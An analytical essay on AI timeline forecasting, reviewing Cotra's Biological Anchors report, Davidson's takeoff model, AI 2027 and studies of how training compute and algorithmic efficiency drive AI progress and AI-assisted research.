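A forecast of training compute gives the size of the largest training run that companies will be able to afford. To turn that into a date for some level of AI ability, a forecaster also needs to estimate how much compute the ability requires and how fast better algorithms lower that requirement. Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), usually called Biological Anchors, combined these estimates for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It was the best-known AI timeline forecast of the early 2020s, and its median date was about 2050. Forecasters now mostly argue about dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

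Later writers called the growing quantity in these forecasts "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as much computing as those of 2020 to reach the same result, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 equals 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. The forecast date is the year when effective compute reaches the requirement. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said she used the date when someone could afford the training run as a proxy for the date of transformative AI.

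### Six estimates of the computing required

Cotra's main estimates start from the human brain. She calculated the training requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of FLOP the AI performs for each second of thinking at human speed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she set F ten times higher because the neural networks of 2020 seemed less sophisticated than the brain. P is the number of parameters, the values a network learns in training. She put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly fewer than the brain's synapses, by assuming the same ratio of computing to parameters as in the largest networks of the time. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed, which grows with P. The constants K and α were measured on existing networks.

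H is the horizon length, which is how long the AI must think before it gets useful feedback. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. A network that answers customer service calls can probably learn from a few minutes of conversation or less. But transformative work may need abilities like those that natural selection shaped over human generations, and learning them may take feedback on years of activity. If each example is ten million times as long, a training run needs ten million times as much computing, so changing H alone raises the median requirement from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

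Three other anchors do not use this calculation or change part of it. The table lists all six, with Cotra's assumptions about how better algorithms would lower each requirement.

| Anchor | Basis | FLOP needed with 2020 algorithms | Time to halve | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing a brain does while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100× |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100× |
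| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000× |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, slower feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000× |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000× |
| Evolution | Computing done by all animals' brains over evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000× |

According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and reserved 10% for the possibility that transformative AI needs more computation than any of them implies. The resulting distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude.

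### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then forecast the largest training run anyone could afford. She assumed that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost $1 billion and that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years.

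Under the medium-horizon anchor, spending grows by a factor of 1.41 a year, FLOP per dollar by 1.32 and algorithmic efficiency by 1.41, so effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, or 0.42 orders of magnitude. By 2025, better algorithms have cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 5 × 10³³ FLOP, which is 7.1 orders of magnitude more than an affordable training run would use. Closing that gap takes 17 years, until about 2042. The ceilings on spending and algorithms delay the date by a year or two.

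Cotra did this for the whole distribution. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled a median of about 2050 and a chance of TAI by 2036 of about 15%. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, gives the median as 2052. Cotra also published conservative and aggressive versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance of TAI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in her best guess and 45% in the aggressive one.

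When Ajeya Cotra posted the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its inputs were not well established. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that she had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirement and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Those three growth factors turned out to matter more than the 2020 requirement.

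### Grading the growth factors

Cotra's 2020 forecast of training compute for 2025 was close. She expected a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. The largest run when she made the forecast had used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a thousandth as much. Her spending forecast was also much closer than that of superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her inputs with answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster there expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and spending to double only every 8.4 years after that. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, cost an estimated $400 million. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was 2.5 times that, and the superforecasters' figure was about one-eleventh of it.

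Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander compared the report's growth rates with measurements that John Crox had taken from Epoch AI the year before. The table shows those measurements beside the rates Cotra used for the years after 2025.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
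| Training compute | 1.9× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2–1.4× | 3× |
| Effective compute | about 2.5× | 10.7× |

Alexander judges that Cotra was close on spending and on FLOP per dollar, and attributes the rest of the error in training compute to the length of training runs, which she left out. After allowing for the 1.4-fold yearly growth in run length, the measured yearly growth factor for training compute is still about 1.4 times Cotra's, a gap that would compound to 29-fold over a decade. Her forecast for 2025 came out right because she expected spending to jump to $1 billion by then. She also expected spending growth to slow afterwards, which has not happened.

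Alexander says the earlier forecasts expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Crox says 2.5-fold. The original assumptions support Crox's figure. Cotra's three rates multiply to between 2.3 and 2.6, depending on the anchor, and the settings in Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Crox updated, also come to roughly 2.5. The 3.6 is probably a mistake, since Alexander's review gives the same number for the measured growth in training compute.

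The choice matters because the gap is so large. Alexander puts it at 12 orders of magnitude above the largest training run of 2020.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cross 12 | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 0.40 | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6× | 0.56 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7× | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 |

Growth of 2.5 times a year gives 2050, Cotra's median, which is further evidence that she effectively used that rate.

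If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020, Grok 4's training run in mid-2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, roughly 50 times what Cotra's medium-horizon assumptions gave. If effective compute grew only 2.5-fold a year from that level, it would reach the medium-horizon requirement in about 2039, three years earlier than under her assumptions. If it keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach it around the end of 2030. Most of the difference between the old dates and the new ones therefore depends on whether the recent growth continues.

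### The study behind the algorithm forecast

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this factor than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They took six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program. The newest needed 44 times less computing than AlexNet. The computing required therefore halved about every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency growing by a factor of 1.7 a year.

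Cotra then assumed a slower rate of one halving every two to three and a half years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on image classification, which has a simple and well-defined score, but nobody could work directly on a transformative model because none existed. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. Another survey she knew of, covering six areas of computing, suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months.

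On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the error in her rate came from the study and one third from her adjustment. If she had used the study's rate unchanged, her forecast would have had effective compute growing by a factor of about 3.2 a year and taking 24 years, instead of 30, to grow by 12 orders of magnitude. The forecast date would still have been more than a decade later than the date implied by growth of 10.7 times a year.

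The study measured progress on matching a 2012 image classifier, which was a fairly easy task by 2019, while companies training the largest language models work at the limit of what is possible. According to Alexander, later research found that the speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between an easy task, on which researchers have already found most of the savings, and a hard one. Sherry and Thompson found a similar pattern in ordinary algorithms, where better methods save more on larger problems.

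Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress also look wrong. She allowed the medium-horizon requirement to fall at most 1,000-fold by 2100. At a threefold improvement per year, algorithms would reach that ceiling by late 2026, and would have passed the 100-fold ceiling for the short-horizon anchor in 2024. However, researchers measured the threefold rate on language models, and nobody knows whether it applies to the kind of model Cotra had in mind.

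### Davidson's takeoff model and its update

In 2023 Davidson extended Biological Anchors in a report for Open Philanthropy, where Cotra had written hers. He multiplied the same three growth factors and kept her distribution for the requirement, but made three main changes. He assumed that companies could spend more on the largest run, that many copies of a trained AI could work together, and that AI could speed up research on chips and algorithms. These changes moved the median from 2053, the figure he used for Biological Anchors, to 2043.

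Davidson also estimated how long "takeoff" would last, meaning the time between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that can do all of them. His best guess was that this takes four orders of magnitude more effective compute, though he thought anything from one to eight orders was plausible. In a simple version without AI help, effective compute first grew 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, then 0.4 once companies could no longer give the largest training run a greater share of the world's AI chips. The average was 0.5, so takeoff lasted eight years. Modeling bottlenecks in more detail lengthened that to 12 years, and including AI's help with research shortened it to five. When he ran the model many times with random values for the uncertain inputs, the median fell to about three years.

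Davidson wrote that algorithmic efficiency was already doubling about once a year, but the settings in the interactive version of his model imply growth by a factor of about 1.25 a year before AI starts to help. His written estimate was much closer to the measured threefold growth than the rate in the model.

With its original settings, the model forecast full automation of the economy in 2040. In 2025, Crox replaced its growth rates with Epoch AI's, which raised growth in effective compute from 2.5 times to about 12 times a year. He also lowered the requirement.

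| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox then assumed slower future growth, because companies may be unable to keep raising their spending, and got an average of 2030 across his scenarios. Faster growth alone had moved the date by about six years, and the lower requirement had moved it by a similar amount. Alexander reports the 2030 average as what Davidson's model gives "with Epoch's numbers", and concludes that correcting the growth rates alone would have produced a forecast close to today's views, which Crox's figures don't support.

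The second change rests on much weaker evidence. Crox assumed that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research (he considered a range from 1% to 10%), then used Davidson's curve to calculate how much more computing the rest would take. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, a 5,000-fold cut based mostly on a judgement about what those systems could do.

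His most aggressive scenario had AI doing all tasks by the end of 2026, which has not happened. In the central scenario, AI could do at least 20% of AI research tasks by then, which is difficult to check. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, but adds that coding is only one part of AI research. Researchers also spend less of their time on coding as AI takes it over.

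### How the objections to Biological Anchors fared

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, thought the method was unsound. He doubted that the anchors had anything to do with the computing AI would need. He also expected researchers to discover a new approach that could not be modeled as a faster version of the old one. If the current approach would take until the 2050s, he argued, people would probably find a better one first, so the forecast date should be earlier.

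Alexander answers that no such change had happened by early 2026, and that progress had remained smooth and measurable. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. He counts one bend in the trend, starting in 2024, when companies began letting models reason for longer before answering, but he considers it too small to explain much of the error.

Critics of this partial defence think the bend was the kind of change that Yudkowsky had in mind. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.5 times as much as GPT-4, although earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. Test results also suggest that the change was large. Wiblin reports that an index combining 40 tests of AI ability rose steadily from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Training compute did not speed up nearly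 as much. However, longer reasoning makes each answer cost more, which limits how often companies can repeat the gain. When AI agents improved sharply in late 2025, Wiblin could find no better explanation than more computing, more data and more training by trial and error.

The critics also object to averaging the anchors. Most of the computing in the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems probably tell us little about what AI needs. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one barely changes the result. The six medians do average 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, close to the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10³⁴. But this agreement depends on a very low guess offsetting a very high one, so it is poor evidence that either guess came from a sound method.

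Faster growth has made the choice of anchor less important. The table starts from the effective compute of mid-2025 and ignores Cotra's ceilings.

| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2030 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2037 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2039 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2048 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2055 | 2037 |

The requirements in the table differ by a factor of ten billion, which is 25 years of growth at the slower rate but only ten at the faster one. Effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's estimate of 10²⁸ FLOP in about 2024 without producing transformative AI, so the estimate was too low.

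The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model, despite its complexity, simply assumed Moore's law would continue until there was enough computing power for almost any requirement. He added that the algorithm forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Moore's law has mattered less than he expected, because most of the growth so far has come from spending and algorithms. But he was right that the result depended on one or two inputs that Cotra had examined only briefly, including the algorithm forecast, which proved wrong.

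In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using fixed values for the price of computing and for algorithmic progress. He thought ranges that changed over time would have shown more uncertainty. He also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, although he had two more years of data. For example, if training compute grows at Cotra's rate of 1.9 times a year, crossing 12 orders of magnitude from 2020 takes until 2036 if algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year, and until 2054 if they improve by a factor of 1.2. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

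Some readers suspect that the inputs were chosen to fit the conclusion. In the comments on the 2026 review, one reader suggested that social pressure had favoured a date in the 2050s, and that a higher figure for algorithmic progress would have led to changes in other inputs (Astral Codex Ten). A reply, apparently from Alexander, said that Cotra had little choice because Hernandez and Brown's study was the only one of its kind at the time. The reader answered that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her timeline with about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls adjusting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to his own best guess at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Nobody can settle what motivated the original inputs, but a method that allows both 2030 and 2050 depends heavily on the forecaster's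 judgement.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, gave a different defence in the Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued that the report was still useful for setting limits on the date. The report has worked well as a case against very late dates, since AI has kept improving as computing has grown, but it would have been a poor guide for ruling out the early 2030s.

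### Aschenbrenner and AI 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a simpler multiplied forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected training compute and algorithmic efficiency each to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, for a combined gain of three to six orders of magnitude, and probably about five, in the four years after GPT-4. He added a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means giving models tools, memory and time to reason so that people can use more of the models' existing ability. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been about as large, so he thought it strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

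Aschenbrenner's growth rates have held up well. Grok 4 used 25 times as much training compute as GPT-4 and appeared 28 months later, which is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Threefold yearly gains in algorithms add another 0.48, so the total is slightly above his forecast of one order of magnitude a year. But he had seen much more data than Cotra, and he was extending the trends only about three years ahead. His step from effective compute to ability is harder to grade. Nobody measures unhobbling in orders of magnitude, and he compared his total only with earlier models, not with an estimate of how much effective compute was needed. By mid-2026, according to Wiblin, AI agents could finish well-specified software tasks that take a person a day, but they still struggled to run a shop or a café.

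AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Alexander and others published in April 2025, makes many dated predictions. In it, AI takes over all coding at the leading company in early 2027 and then speeds up research so much that superintelligence, AI far better than people at everything, arrives by the end of that year. In early 2026 its writers graded the predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario. They estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

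They reached that figure by giving each category of prediction equal weight, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, which was closer to schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower number because they think growth in computing is easier to predict than what AI can do with it. Most of the written descriptions, such as unreliable agents that companies still found ways to use, matched events. The race between companies was closer than they had expected, with the leader at most two months ahead instead of three to nine.

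Slowing the scenario to 65% of its original pace moves the takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters also expected growth in computing and in the number of researchers to slow, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts for full automation of coding were later than the scenario's. Kokotajlo's median was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s, and both had moved later during 2025. One year of data is a short test, and a constant 65% pace would be surprising in a scenario where most of the progress comes from AI speeding up its own development.

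### How forecasters did on 2025

In a broader test, 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI, took a survey at the end of 2024 and the start of 2025 and forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Latest value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
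| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for test scores were close on average, and people who expected human-level AI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Cotra came third out of the 421. The revenue forecast was 1.9 times too low because its starting figure was out of date and growth was faster than expected. The survey gave revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that was from August 2024, and the total had reached about $6.4 billion by December, which made the forecast 1.36 times too low. Revenue then grew 4.8-fold instead of the expected 3.4-fold, which accounts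 for the remaining factor of 1.4.

Extending the fastest recent growth would have led to the opposite error in 2026. In the five and a half months to May, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year, reaching $47 billion. Wiblin calculated that on this trend Anthropic's revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028. Three more months at that pace would have taken Anthropic alone to about $140 billion in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic together were at $105 billion.

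## Whether the growth factors behind AI progress are independent

Forecasts of effective compute multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency, and most extend each factor at its own rate. If money for larger training runs ran short, such a forecast would slow the growth of compute but leave algorithmic efficiency growing about threefold a year. This assumes the two factors are causally independent, which researchers have found reasons to doubt. Better algorithms seem to need growing compute to discover them and to get their full value, so a slowdown in compute growth would also slow algorithmic progress. But AI systems now do part of the research, so algorithms might instead improve faster while compute growth slows.

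### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large amount of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, and is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. More training compute and better algorithms both lower the loss, so researchers can measure an algorithmic improvement by the compute it saves. If an old method needs 10²¹ FLOP to reach some loss and a new one needs a quarter of that, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of four. "Algorithm" here covers everything except the compute, including the network's design, the training procedure and, in many studies, the choice of data.

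The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. It analysed hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. It put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold, which is 2.5-fold a year if spread evenly over 11 years. That total is 4.3 orders of magnitude, while training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude over the same period, so algorithms supplied a little under 40% of the growth in effective compute.

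Ho and colleagues compared models that others had trained. Newer models tended to be both larger and better designed, so the effects of size and design are hard to separate. Parker Whitfill of MIT argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten.

### Removing innovations one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring its parts in experiments. They took a small Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one modern component at a time with an older version (an ablation). They then measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss.

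| Component | What it does | Compute saved by the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the weights | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44× |
| Activation function | Transforms each unit's output | 1.17× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of the adjustments over time | under 1.05× |

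The team then changed several components together. If the separate gains multiplied, a modern Transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than one built in the style of 2017, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the whole step from an LSTM, the leading design before Transformers, to a modern Transformer, the separate gains multiply to 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparing a network to a car. A Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. When one old part at a time is swapped in, the measured loss therefore includes the effect of the mismatch as well as the part's age. Comparing single training runs instead of fitted curves changes the combined gains from 1.33 to 2.7 and from 7.9 to 5.9, but both still fall short of the products.

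Gains from data and network design seem to combine better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. A statistical model that added one effect for the data and one for the design explained 88% of the variation in test scores, so a good dataset helped old and new designs by similar amounts. The two gains multiply to 44, or about 1.9 times a year, which is slower than the rate Ho and colleagues found. Patel and Han used ten fairly easy tests and training runs about 50 million times smaller than Grok 4's. They expect careful filtering of data to matter less in large networks, which have capacity to spare.

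### Gains that grow with compute

At small scale, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested. To find the rest, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20 million for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. In both designs, loss fell as a power of the training compute C:

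loss = 1.9 + k × C^(−a).

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, because text is partly unpredictable, and k is a constant for each design. The exponent a was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so Transformers gain more from each increase in compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Setting the two formulas equal shows that every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies this ratio by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

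Changing how compute is divided between network size and training text also became more valuable as training runs grew. For the same number of FLOP, a company can train a larger network on less text or a smaller one on more. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022), which introduced the Chinchilla model, found that network size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes more compute as runs get larger.

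The table shows the gains Gundlach and colleagues calculated for 2023, when, by their estimate, training a notable model typically took 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

| Change | Gain | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing network size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All | 3,360× | |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the gain. The total is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000. Better data, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) or many small improvements could explain the difference, or the extrapolation could be wrong.

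The 2023 figure is an extrapolation about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which reached roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP. Widening or narrowing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total gain from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The 88% figure is less sensitive, since the same two changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. Few researchers have looked for better settings for large LSTMs, and finding them could shrink the Transformer's lead. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, which has driven much of the progress since.

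If the finding holds, growing compute causes part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a company using one fixed modern design, with no new ideas, would have measured its efficiency growing 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same models would show no efficiency growth relative to an ordinary Transformer. A forecaster who extended the 63% as a separate factor while compute stayed constant would predict gains that could not happen.

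Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, lists as a limitation that its version of effective compute ignores how an improvement's value changes with scale. The same problem arose with linear programming solvers, because faster computers let people attempt larger problems, where better algorithms save the most computation.

### Time horizons when compute slows

Researchers also need compute to test ideas for new algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out what happens if compute for experiments is the only limit on finding them. It measures AI ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months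 from 2019 to 2025.

The model starts by assuming that the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. Writing g for a growth rate on a logarithmic scale,

g(Y) = γ × [g(C) + g(A)].

The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. The model then needs a rule for how algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard one from the economics of research, in which progress depends on the compute E spent on experiments and ideas can get harder to find as algorithms improve:

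dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can be steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means β × g(A) = λ × g(E). So algorithms improve λ/β times as fast as compute for experiments grows. If experiments and training runs each take a constant share of a company's compute, both grow at the same rate g, and

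g(Y) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, about half of the growth in time horizons comes directly from training compute and half from algorithms. The table compares the resulting doubling time of the time horizon with the doubling time in a forecast where algorithms keep improving at their old pace.

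| Growth in compute per year | Algorithms keep their old pace | Algorithms depend on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 6.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 2× | 9.1 months | 13.6 months |
| None | 13.9 months | Growth fades towards zero |

Slowing from fourfold to twofold growth halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster who assumes causal independence would expect the time horizon's doubling time to lengthen by about a third, but in the model it doubles.

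Whitfill and colleagues based a projection on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, which implied slower growth in compute from about 2028. They held growth constant after 2030 and let FLOP per dollar improve at its past rate. In their projection, AI completes month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

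As evidence, they used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but share their algorithms. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. A fit with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other tests, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models. With a curve that allows for this flattening, the forecast delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

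This evidence shows how ability rises with compute when algorithms stay the same, but it doesn't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when experiments get less compute. Data from 2019 to 2025 can't settle that, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily. Forecasters of solar costs had the same problem. Production grew so steadily that they couldn't tell whether costs fell with production or with time.

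### Can research labour replace compute?

The main model leaves out labour, which excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model. They cite Ho and Whitfill's (2025) estimate that labour has a weight of about 0.67 in OpenAI's algorithmic research and compute for experiments has 0.33. OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. With labour included, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

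The result changes little because the number of human researchers grows slowly, but research labour could grow much faster if AI did the research. In the same formula, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to keep time horizons on their old path. No company could hire people that fast, but AI systems that improve each year and run in many copies might supply that much labour.

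How much extra labour speeds up AI research when compute is fixed depends on how well labour can replace compute, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. A common formula, which Ryan Greenblatt has used for AI companies, makes progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Quadrupling labour then speeds up research 2.1 times, and adding more labour can increase the speedup without limit. If progress instead follows the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute), quadrupling labour speeds up research 1.6 times. Even unlimited labour can't more than double the speed, because researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

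Davidson, who built the takeoff model, argues that runaway progress depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above one, each round of improvement by AI researchers comes faster than the last. The estimates that Whitfill and colleagues cite suggest that research at OpenAI would not meet this condition. With compute fixed, only labour can grow, so the number to compare with one is 0.95 × 0.67, or 0.64. If a 10% gain in efficiency yielded 10% more AI labour, progress would slow down. For progress to speed up, labour would have to grow about 1.6 times as fast as efficiency.

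The growth factors behind AI progress may not be independent, because better algorithms make AI researchers more skilled as well as more numerous. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes from recent evidence that a moderate rise in AI ability produced a large rise in useful research labour.

Scale-dependent algorithms, which give larger gains in larger training runs, weaken the case for runaway progress because past gains came while training compute was growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. If the 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, the algorithms appear to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵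 FLOP, the 2025 algorithms might need just 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, a 2.5-fold gain. The smaller figure applies if compute stops growing.

Davidson thinks this correction is small, because he expects companies to compare each model with one from a few months earlier. Gundlach and colleagues' results support him. Even a change as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers would inflate a comparison across a threefold increase in compute by only about 1.5 times. The gains accumulated over six years were so large because compute rose by several orders of magnitude in that time.

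### Did AI speed up research in 2026?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where a METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, compute and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speedup. It thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

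The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the tests and falling to 1.4 when they included models from other companies. Outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

If the pace did double, mainly because of more labour, the strongest bottleneck theories are wrong, because a doubling would require unlimited labour under the harmonic-mean formula. Davidson draws this conclusion but adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, a version of the theory he always considered more plausible.

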